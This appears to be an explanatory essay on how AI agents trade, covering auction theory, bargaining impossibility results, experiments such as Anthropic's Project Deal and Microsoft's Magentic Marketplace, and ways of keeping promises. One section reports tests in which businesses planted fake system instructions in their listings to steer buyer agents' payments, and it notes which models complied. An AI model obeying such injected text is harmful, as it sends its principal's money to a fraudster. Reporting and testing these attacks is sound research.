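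An auction can capture most of the possible gain from trade even when buyers bid at random. Suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at *b*, which is less than 1. Each buyer bids at random between zero and its value, and the highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid very nearly *b*, so the best buyer loses whenever its own bid is below *b*. This happens with probability *b* and wastes 1 − *b*, so the expected loss is *b*(1 − *b*), which is never more than a quarter. The loss stays small because the rivals win often only when their value is close to 1, such as 0.9, and little is wasted. A lottery among the same buyers would nearly always pick one who values the unit at *b*. According to Sunder, letting sellers name prices too raises the guaranteed minimum from 75% of the possible gain to 81%, provided that the traders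 can keep bidding. If the auction stops after one round, the minimum is 50%.

Letting traders quote more than once can greatly increase the gains they realise. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that Gode and Sunder's auction cancelled all standing offers after every trade, which let the remaining traders quote again. With 200 random traders, this version realised 91% of the surplus on average, compared with 50% when each trader could quote only once.

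Chupilkin's continuous double auction also gave each agent one turn per period, so its 71.5% is more comparable to the 50% than to the 91%. The comparison is rough because the two markets differ in size and in their values, but it suggests that the models' intelligence partly made up for the lack of a second chance. A better rule helped more than a better model. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-5 mini by 3 to 18 points under all five rules, while moving GPT-5 mini from bilateral bargaining to the call market added 38 points.

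There is an important objection to calling the random traders unintelligent, which is that they follow a rule of refusing any deal that loses money. Gode and Sunder described this ban on bidding above one's value as a budget constraint that the market enforces. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could enforce it, because the organisers do not know what a good is worth to a buyer and cannot stop her from bringing more money than that. The constraint is therefore part of the traders' own behaviour, and random traders without it do not reach efficiency. Prices also failed to settle in the simulations. Their typical standard deviation within a period was 8.5, compared with 1.7 among human traders. Units ended up with roughly the right people, but prices that vary this much are a poor guide for anyone making plans, which was Hayek's reason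 for caring about prices.

Once traders can recognise and refuse a loss, the rules therefore largely determine whether possible gains become trades. Current AI agents can mostly do this if someone has told them their limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models negotiate product prices 15,000 times. In a third of these negotiations, no price could benefit both sides. No model accepted a loss in more than 0.4% of these cases as a buyer or 2.3% as a seller. In Chupilkin's markets, the software enforced the limit by lowering any bid above the buyer's value and raising any ask below the seller's cost.

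### Auctions that reward honest bids

In most of these markets, and in Economy of Minds' auction, a bid affects the price the bidder pays, so a buyer has reason to bid less than the item is worth to it. In 1961, the economist William Vickrey analysed a rule that removes this reason, the *second-price auction*. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

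Suppose an hour on a server is worth 7 to a company, and the highest rival bid is 5. The company wins with any bid above 5 and pays 5, so bidding 6 instead of 7 saves nothing, and would lose the hour if a rival bid 6.50. If the highest rival bid is 8, the company can win only by paying 8 for something worth 7. Bidding 7 is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. The company's agent does not need to guess what its rivals will bid, and the hour goes to whoever values it most.

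In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy, but agents still have to recognize this. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49, using four older models that still made mistakes. All four bid too low on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B), whereas people in such experiments usually bid too high. GPT-4o's written plans suggest that it bid low because it used the same approach as in auctions where the winner pays its own bid and bidding low makes sense. It planned to bid below its value in 68% of its plans for second-price auctions and 66% of its plans for the other kind.

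An ascending clock makes the second-price rule easier to follow. The price rises in small steps, each bidder decides only whether to stay, and the last one left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. With the clock, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20. In the sealed version, telling the models that their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about what their rivals would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models already bid close to their true values, so this problem may have mostly disappeared.

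Bidders in a second-price auction also have to trust the auctioneer, who could see a top bid of 7 and invent a rival bid of 6.90 to raise the price the winner pays. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction platform for AI agents modelled on online advertising exchanges, which it describes as typically second-price. That description is dated, since Google's ad exchange switched in 2019 to charging winners their own bids.

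The second-price rule gives buyers no reason to lie about their values. If the seller also has a secret cost, the trading rule must give neither side a reason to lie. One way is to make the sale whenever the buyer's stated value is higher than the seller's stated cost, with the buyer paying that cost and the seller receiving that value. Neither can then improve its own price by lying. But in the dataset sale, with a cost of 60 and a value of 100, the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would receive 100, so someone else would have to provide the other 40.

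### What two bargainers cannot achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no cleverer scheme avoids this difficulty. Their theorem has these conditions:

- One seller owns a single object that cannot be divided, and one buyer wants it.
- Each knows its own figure (cost or value) and regards the other's as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, and every figure in each range is possible.
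- The two ranges overlap, so the parties do not know whether there is anything to gain.
- Both care only about their expected gain in money and the object, and neither minds risk.
- Each acts in its own interest, and may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, given its own figure.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no trading rule has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

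The theorem depends on its conditions. If everyone knows that the dataset costs between 20 and 60 and is worth between 70 and 100, a fixed price of 65 always produces a sale. The theorem can also fail when only a few costs and values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces a sale in the one case where there is a gain. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describes private information as a fundamental transaction cost because of this theorem.

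The theorem covers every way of bargaining, including a long conversation between two AI agents. If some procedure always found the efficient outcome, a mediator could ask both parties for their true figures, work out what each would have done in that procedure and carry out the result. Neither would have a reason to lie to the mediator, since lying would have the same effect as playing the original procedure differently, which they already had no reason to do. So we only need to consider rules under which both parties report honestly. A buyer who slightly understates its value loses only the sales on which it would have gained almost nothing, and pays less on the others. To make honesty worthwhile for both parties, the rule has to give them more in total than the sale produces.

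For a worked case, suppose that the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The value is higher half the time, by 1/3 on average, so the possible surplus is 1/6 per meeting. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under the best feasible rule, trade takes place only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A gap of size *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, so

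expected surplus = ∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from *d* = 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

The rule realises 84% of the possible gains of 1/6. It misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. A fixed price of 1/2, which leaves nothing to bargain over, would realise 1/8, or 75% of the possible gains.

Under the best rule, each party names a price, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the average of the two. When costs and values range from 0 to 100, in one equilibrium the seller asks two-thirds of its cost plus 25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 8.33. The data firm, with a cost of 60, asks 65. A buyer with a value of 100 bids 75, and they trade at 70. A buyer with a value of 80 bids only 61.67, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20 that they could have shared.

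This is close to the bilateral bargaining in Chupilkin's experiment, where the agents realised 56% of the surplus. They would have realised about 74% if they had used the same formulas, and random pairing allows at most 84%. Their situation differed from the theorem's because their values were fixed and they saw the results of earlier periods. Still, the gap between 56% and 74% suggests that much of their loss came from poor bidding and could be avoided, so the theorem does not explain every failed negotiation between AI agents.

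The outcome is worse if the two parties can trade only through a broker that sets prices to maximise its own profit. Trade then takes place only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2. The surplus falls to 1/12, half of what is possible, and the broker takes half of the remaining surplus. On the scale from 0 to 100, a trade would need a gain of at least 50, so the dataset sale, with its gain of 40, would not happen. This is a reason to care about who owns the marketplace as well as about its rules.

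### Ways around the theorem, and whether AI agents could use them

The theorem is about two parties, and the problem it describes shrinks as more join. In a call market with hundreds of traders on each side, one bid hardly affects the price, so a trader gains little by misstating what the good is worth to them. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several papers proving that trade becomes efficient in the limit as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. AI agents could help by searching widely and gathering bids with little effort. This works for standard goods such as server hours, but helps less with a custom job that only one supplier can do. A hundred copies of a model that bid for the same owner also count as only one trader.

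An outside subsidy can also make every worthwhile trade happen, but it is expensive. In the worked case, the smallest subsidy that does this averages 16.7 per meeting on the scale from 0 to 100, as much as the entire surplus. The parties could raise this money themselves if they signed up before learning their own cost or value. If a platform has the buyer pay the seller's cost and gives the seller the buyer's value, each party gains 16.7 per meeting on average, and the platform loses 16.7. If the platform charges each party 8.3 in advance, it breaks even on average, and both parties still expect to gain 8.3.

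Both would join voluntarily if they did so before they knew their own figures. A buyer who already knows the dataset is worth 20 to it expects to gain only 2 from the meeting and would refuse to pay 8.3. Companies whose agents meet thousands of times a day could plausibly sign up for a year at a time, since they do not yet know what each item will be worth, but they would have to be unable to back out of individual meetings. The two agents could also cheat the platform together, with the buyer claiming a value of 100 and the seller a cost of 0.

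The remaining option is to make the information less private. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* credits Preston McAfee and Philip Reny with showing in 1992 that it matters how the parties' private information is related. For example, if datasets that cost more to collect also tend to be worth more, each party's report is evidence about the other's figure. A rule can then add side bets that a liar would lose on average.

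AI agents might also prove their figures. A seller could show its computing bills, or both agents could submit their price limits to a program that reveals only whether a deal is possible and at what price. Sellers with high costs would want to offer proof because it supports a high price. Buyers would then suspect that a seller without proof has low costs, which gives other sellers a reason to offer proof too.

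Buyers' values are much harder to prove. A program can verify that an agent's instructions set a limit of 70, but an owner who expects the inspection can write 70 when the dataset is worth 100 to them. The agent's limit really is 70, but the owner has the same incentive to understate the value when instructing the agent.

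## How well do AI agents trade on people's behalf?

A trading rule can only use the price limits that agents give it, so an agent that trades for a person must first find out that person's limit. Suppose Ana and Ben leave the sale of Ana's folding bike to AI agents. Ana would accept no less than 40 and Ben would pay up to 90, so a sale would create a surplus of 50.

Ana's agent might misjudge what she wants. If it assumes she would accept 30, it may sell the bike for 35, which leaves her 5 worse off than if she had kept it. If it assumes she wants at least 95, there is no sale and the whole gain of 50 from trading is lost.

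Even an agent that knows Ana's limit might bargain badly. If it settles for 45, Ana gains 5 and Ben gains 45. The bad bargaining costs Ana money but doesn't reduce the total surplus.

Ben's agent might also manipulate Ana's. For example, it could invent a safety recall to make the bike seem worthless, then buy it for 10. Ana would lose 30, even though her agent started with the right limit.

### Learning what the principal wants

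In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away. Each person chatted with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for about five minutes about what they like to read. A Claude agent then pitched and haggled with other people's agents on an open trading floor to find that person a book. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, and their rankings agreed with their agents' rankings on 61% of pairs of books.

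Anthropic calls this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books form 45 pairs, so the agents ordered about 27 of them correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. To see what that could mean for trade, suppose two agents consider swapping their principals' books. Each principal is equally likely to prefer either book, each agent judges its own principal's preference correctly 61% of the time, and the swap goes ahead if both agents approve.

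| Result of an approved swap | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both people gain | 0.61 × 0.61 | 37% |
| One gains and one loses | 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 | 48% |
| Both lose | 0.39 × 0.39 | 15% |

Both agents expect each of these swaps to be an improvement, yet more than 60% of the swaps leave somebody with a book they like less. The harm is probably less than this rate would imply, because an agent is most likely to confuse two books that its principal likes about equally, and then the mistake matters little.

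Anthropic found that the agents performed well once trading began. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. These findings are compatible. A better negotiator can get the most popular novel for its principal, but someone else then goes without it. If the agents are wrong about who likes which books, a trade can leave both principals worse off, however well the agents negotiate.

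In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent whose principal had been interviewed for less than ten minutes bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had a good idea of his taste but did not know what he owned, and the rules did not let agents consult anyone once trading had started.

A longer interview would help, but it would use up the time that people hope to save by delegating. Aldridge (2026) argues in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that new trading technologies have shifted the main limit on market design from traders' rationality to speed, then to control over the order of transactions, and now to how many dimensions of their preferences participants can report. A bid for a server hour is a single number, but a person's preferences about a snowboard cover its length, condition and price, and whether they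 need one at all. An agent that understands ordinary language can take in more of this than an order form can, but only if the person thinks to mention it or the agent asks.

### What a stronger model is worth

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long classified market for second-hand goods, among 69 of its San Francisco employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they might sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee received a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack in ordinary language, without a fixed negotiating procedure.

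Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The participants did not know about the difference in models, or which run was real, until they had answered a survey. The real run was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to hand over the goods.

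The table shows how people did with Opus compared with Haiku. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
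| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The average item sold for $20.05 and the median item for $12, so a difference of $2.50 is noticeable. Some gaps were far larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

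Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Much of that $5.55 gap probably reflects different goods, because the table, which compares sales of the same item, gives only $2.45. Anthropic adds that even the table's price estimates could overstate bargaining skill, because Opus agents may have been better at finding promising deals.

These price gaps mostly reflect how the agents divided the surplus, so stronger models can be a poor investment for users as a group. Suppose a stronger model costs $2 more per deal and improves its user's price by $2.50 against a weaker model. Each side is then 50 cents better off upgrading, whether or not the other side has upgraded. But once both have upgraded, the price is back where it started and each has spent an extra $2, which makes this a social dilemma.

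The upgrade would be worth more if it also led to trades that would not otherwise happen. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4. But Opus users may have made some of those deals in place of Haiku users who wanted the same things.

Participants' instructions had much less influence. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify people who had asked for a hard bargainer. Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and did not pay less when buying. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Anthropic notes that these results are somewhat in tension with a 2025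 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. Project Deal had 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one told Claude that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Nobody's income depended on the result. The experiment shows that the choice of model can affect prices even in these conditions, but it provides little evidence of how either model would do against a professional seller.

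### Choosing among hundreds of sellers

An agent that shops online has to find a seller before it can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated this at Microsoft with up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. Each customer's agent searched a directory, wrote to businesses, received proposals and paid for one. The search returned only names and descriptions, so the agent had to ask businesses about prices and amenities.

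Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with a simple formula:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The value is $22, so paying $10 at a suitable restaurant yields a gain of $12. Paying $8 at a restaurant without live music yields a loss of $8, because the meal is counted as worthless. A real customer would still get some value from the meal, so this scoring is harsh on agents that ask too few questions.

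When the software gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, leaving it only to check the details and choose, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The leading commercial models did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but they still beat a buyer who knew every price and picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Asking about amenities was therefore worth more than knowing all the prices, at least under this scoring.

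Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses gives the agent more to read and makes early proposals more likely to be bad.

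The agents usually accepted the first proposal they received, which gave early proposals an advantage. Across all the models, agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The least biased result was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

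Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, but it costs the customer more on average when prices differ. Suppose three suitable restaurants each charge a random price between $10 and $20. The first to reply charges $15 on average, while the cheapest of the three charges $12.50. The loss grows once restaurants learn how the agents choose, because the restaurant that replies fastest can then charge $20 and still get the order. A platform could prevent this by holding all proposals until a deadline, as a call market does, so that a fast reply brings no advantage. Better agents could also wait for more offers, and models released since these tests may already do so.

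### Manipulation by the other side

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had never won or made up satisfied customers, and others spread fear about their competitors. In the more technical attacks, known as *prompt injection*, the description contained fake system instructions telling agents which business to choose. The researchers counted how many payments went to the cheating business.

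These methods had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the more forceful kind of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the cheating business. Fake awards and invented customers also worked on the small models.

The tests used models from 2025 and earlier, and the stronger ones did much better, which suggests that such crude tricks will become less effective. But the cheating businesses used texts written in advance, and a real fraudster could keep changing the message until something worked. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of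 its stock.

Agents sometimes trade badly even when customers make little effort to trick them. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes but resumed within days. It also bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss, and the shop lost money. Anthropic thinks many of these mistakes came from a lack of careful prompts and business tools. A more basic difficulty may be that developers train such models to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, and a shop's customers want lower prices.

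Ordinary software can prevent the worst of these losses, as it did in Chupilkin's markets. If Ana enters a minimum of 40 in a program that her agent cannot override, the program will block a sale at 10, even if a buyer convinces the agent with a story about a safety recall. A buyer is harder to protect. If Ben's limit is 90 and a seller lies to his agent about a cracked frame, the software will still let the agent pay 85, because it checks only the price.

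### Can people tell that they got a worse deal?

Project Deal participants who lost money by having a weaker agent do not seem to have noticed. After seeing the results of all four runs, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant.

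Anthropic also asked participants to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold for them. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed runs and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's conclusion that participants could not perceive the inequality is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference. The bundles also contained different things, and someone may sensibly prefer the one with the lamp she wanted even if she paid $3 too much for it. The fairness ratings are better evidence because they concern single deals. They also make sense, since $38 for a broken bike sounds reasonable to anyone who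 does not know that the same buyer would have paid $65.

This affects what it means to consent to a deal. If Ana's agent sells the bike for 45, the sale counts as voluntary and leaves her better off. She may even be glad she delegated it, since avoiding an evening of haggling can be worth getting 20 less for the bike. In Project Deal, 46% of those who answered said they would pay for such a service. But Ana can only make an informed choice to delegate if she has some idea of how much her agent is costing her, which she can't learn from the sale itself.

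One safeguard is to have people approve each deal, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents should assist people rather than replace them when the stakes are high. Approval would protect Ana if her agent tried to sell for 35, because she knows she would rather keep the bike. It would also have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard. It would not help her much with the offer of 45, which she has good reason to accept if she thinks it is the best she can get. Approval therefore works best against deals that leave a person worse off than no deal, and does little to prevent deals that give nearly all the surplus to the other side.

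To notice the second kind, Ana needs something to compare the price with. She could use recent prices for similar bikes or a quote from another agent, but neither would help much with an unusual item. Anthropic could measure the gap only because it ran the same market several times with different models. A consumer organisation could similarly test competing agents in identical simulated markets and publish the results. The results would show which agents tend to get worse prices, though not whether a particular sale had gone badly. If agents differ this much over cheap second-hand goods, the differences could add up to serious inequality over the years, especially if richer people can afford better agents.

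In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) points out that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only the outcomes. He asks whether someone harmed by one can reach anybody with the authority to correct it. A person in Ana's position would have trouble even making the complaint, since her only evidence is a sale she agreed to at a price that looked fair.

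## What makes agents keep their promises when cheating pays?

After two agents agree on a deal, each still has to carry out its part. The data firm can take the payment and send an empty file, and a buyer that receives the data first can refuse to pay. The two dealers who leave bags for each other have the same problem. Each gets 3 if both are honest, but a dealer who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0.

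Four common remedies are repeated dealings, reputation, mediators and contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. In its tests, AI models did far better with some of these remedies than with others.

### Dealing with the same partner again

Suppose the dealers exchange bags every week, and each fills his bag until the other cheats once, then never fills it again. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. A dealer who keeps his promise earns R = 3 every week, while one who cheats earns T = 5 once and P = 1 every week after that.

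Let *d* be the weight a dealer puts on next week's payoff relative to this week's. It can simply be the probability that there will be a next week. A payoff of *x* every week is then worth *x* + *dx* + *d*²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − *d*), so keeping the promise pays if

R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Cheating gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later week. If each week has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the expected later losses are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which equals the gain. If the chance is 90%, they are 18, and cheating is a bad idea. But even a partner who has been honest for years over small deals has reason to cheat on an unusually large order that offers him a gain of more than 18.

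The argument also fails if both dealers know which week is the last. If it is week ten, nobody can retaliate afterward, so both cheat that week. Being honest in week nine then can't secure honesty in week ten, so both cheat in week nine as well, and so on back to the start. People do not reason this strictly, and some AI models don't either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on ten-round social dilemmas, including one with exactly these payoffs, in which the models were told the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

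Under permanent retaliation, a single accident ends cooperation. If each dealer packs an empty bag by mistake 1% of the time, there is an even chance that this happens within 35 weeks. *Tit-for-tat*, the strategy that did best in Axelrod's tournaments, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, so a player who cheats can regain the partner's cooperation by cooperating again. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this strategy. It cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of defections.

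Permanent cheating is also an equilibrium, at any value of *d*, because neither dealer gains by filling his bag if he expects the other to leave an empty one every week.

Lopsided arrangements can also last. Suppose A cheats every second week, B fills his bag every week, and both stop filling their bags for good if either departs from this pattern. A averages 4 a week and B averages 1.5. B accepts this if another week is at least 85% likely, because retaliating would leave him with 1. According to the *folk theorem*, which game theorists knew for years before anyone published it, threats of retaliation can sustain almost any pattern that gives each party more than it could secure alone, if the future matters enough. Repeated dealing therefore makes honest trade possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the parties may settle on a different pattern.

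### Reputations, mediators and contracts

If the dealers change partners every week, the victim of a cheat has no chance to retaliate, and somebody else has to do it. A *reputation* system shows each agent what its new partner did in the past. Suppose that dealers leave empty bags for known cheats and full bags for everyone else, but see a partner's record only with probability *q*. A cheat gets 1 from partners who have seen his record and 5 from the others, for an average of 5 − 4*q* instead of the 3 he would earn by staying honest. The condition for honesty becomes

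*d* × *q* ≥ 0.5

If there is an 80% chance that interactions will continue for another week, at least five in every eight partners must see an agent's record for it to deter cheating. This assumes that records are accurate and that cheaters can't return under new names.

A reputation system also needs a rule for judging agents who punish cheats. A dealer who punishes a known cheat by leaving him an empty bag now has an empty bag on his own record. To see that it was justified, his next partner must also look up the cheat's record, and perhaps the records of the cheat's earlier partners. Under a rule called *standing*, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, an agent loses its good name only by cheating a partner who has a good name.

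Mediators and contracts can work even in a single exchange. A *mediator* is a third party that acts for those who delegate to it and announces in advance what it will do. Here, it could announce that it will fill both bags if both dealers delegate, but leave the delegator's bag empty if only one does. If both delegate, each gets 3. A dealer who stays out receives an empty bag and gets at most 1. The one who delegated loses nothing, because he would have left his own bag empty anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone. The mediator needs no power to fine anybody, but both dealers must give it control of their bags and trust it to do as it announced.

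In this literature, a *contract* is an agreement on payments that depend on what each party does. Suppose both dealers agree that anyone who leaves an empty bag for an honest partner must pay that partner 3. This works like the arbiter's fine, except that the money goes to the victim. Cheating an honest partner now yields 2 instead of 5, and filling a bag for a cheat yields 3 instead of 0. Both dealers therefore do best by filling their bags.

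Such payments can also shift the surplus toward one side. One dealer might refuse to sign unless the other also pays him 1.50 per exchange, so that they end up with 4.50 and 1.50. The other still gets 0.50 more than he would if both cheated, so he has reason to accept unless someone offers him a better contract.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents have another option that people lack. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each principal submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before acting. The standard example is CliqueBot, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes as a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both dealers submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. Neither has reason to switch, because a dealer who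 submits any other program gets at most 1. This sustains cooperation in a single exchange without a mediator or payments.

CliqueBot is fragile because any difference in code makes two versions defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two agents that defect because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A program called FairBot avoids this problem by searching for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperating if it finds one. Two FairBots with different code can cooperate, but searching for proofs can take a very long time.

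A method that takes less computation is to run the other program and copy whatever it does. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε and simulates the other the rest of the time. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations has an average length of 20. A program that always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.20, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so in the simplest version of the method the number of simulations can grow without limit.

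It is difficult to apply any of this to language models, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers and nobody can inspect them and prove what it will do next. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes having language models read each other's programs and judge what those programs are likely to do, which is more practical than proof but less certain. The agents would still need to know that the code they read is the code that will run. Owners may also object to showing their agents' code, since it could reveal, for example, the highest price they would pay.

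Readable code does not remove the bad equilibria either. If one dealer submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to submit the same, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows more generally that the original game's equilibria survive. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that programs that can read each other's code can sustain the same outcomes as repeated play, so lopsided outcomes remain possible too.

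### How well AI models use these remedies

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about games with an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain the better outcome in an equilibrium of the modified game. For repetition and reputation, the theorem requires a high enough chance of another round. The proofs use a version of grim trigger, in which everyone follows the better plan and any departure sends the group back to the bad equilibrium. Agents would be willing to carry out these threats if someone did cheat, though with reputation this holds only if they can also see the records of their partners' past partners. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four remedies, so the theorem does not predict what agents will actually do.

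To find out, Tewolde and colleagues had six models from 2024 and 2025 play each other, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played five games:

- a prisoner's dilemma, like the dealers' exchange but with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a public goods game, in which three players can pay into a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally
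- a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player can invest money with another, who decides whether to share the returns
- a stag hunt, in which cooperating is already the best reply to a partner who cooperates

The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the previous three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed an arrangement, all the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one.

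In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table leaves out the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues report separately.

| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
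| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the highest average and worked about equally well in all four games. Repetition did well in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in the public goods game, probably because a player who punishes one partner by not contributing also hurts the other.

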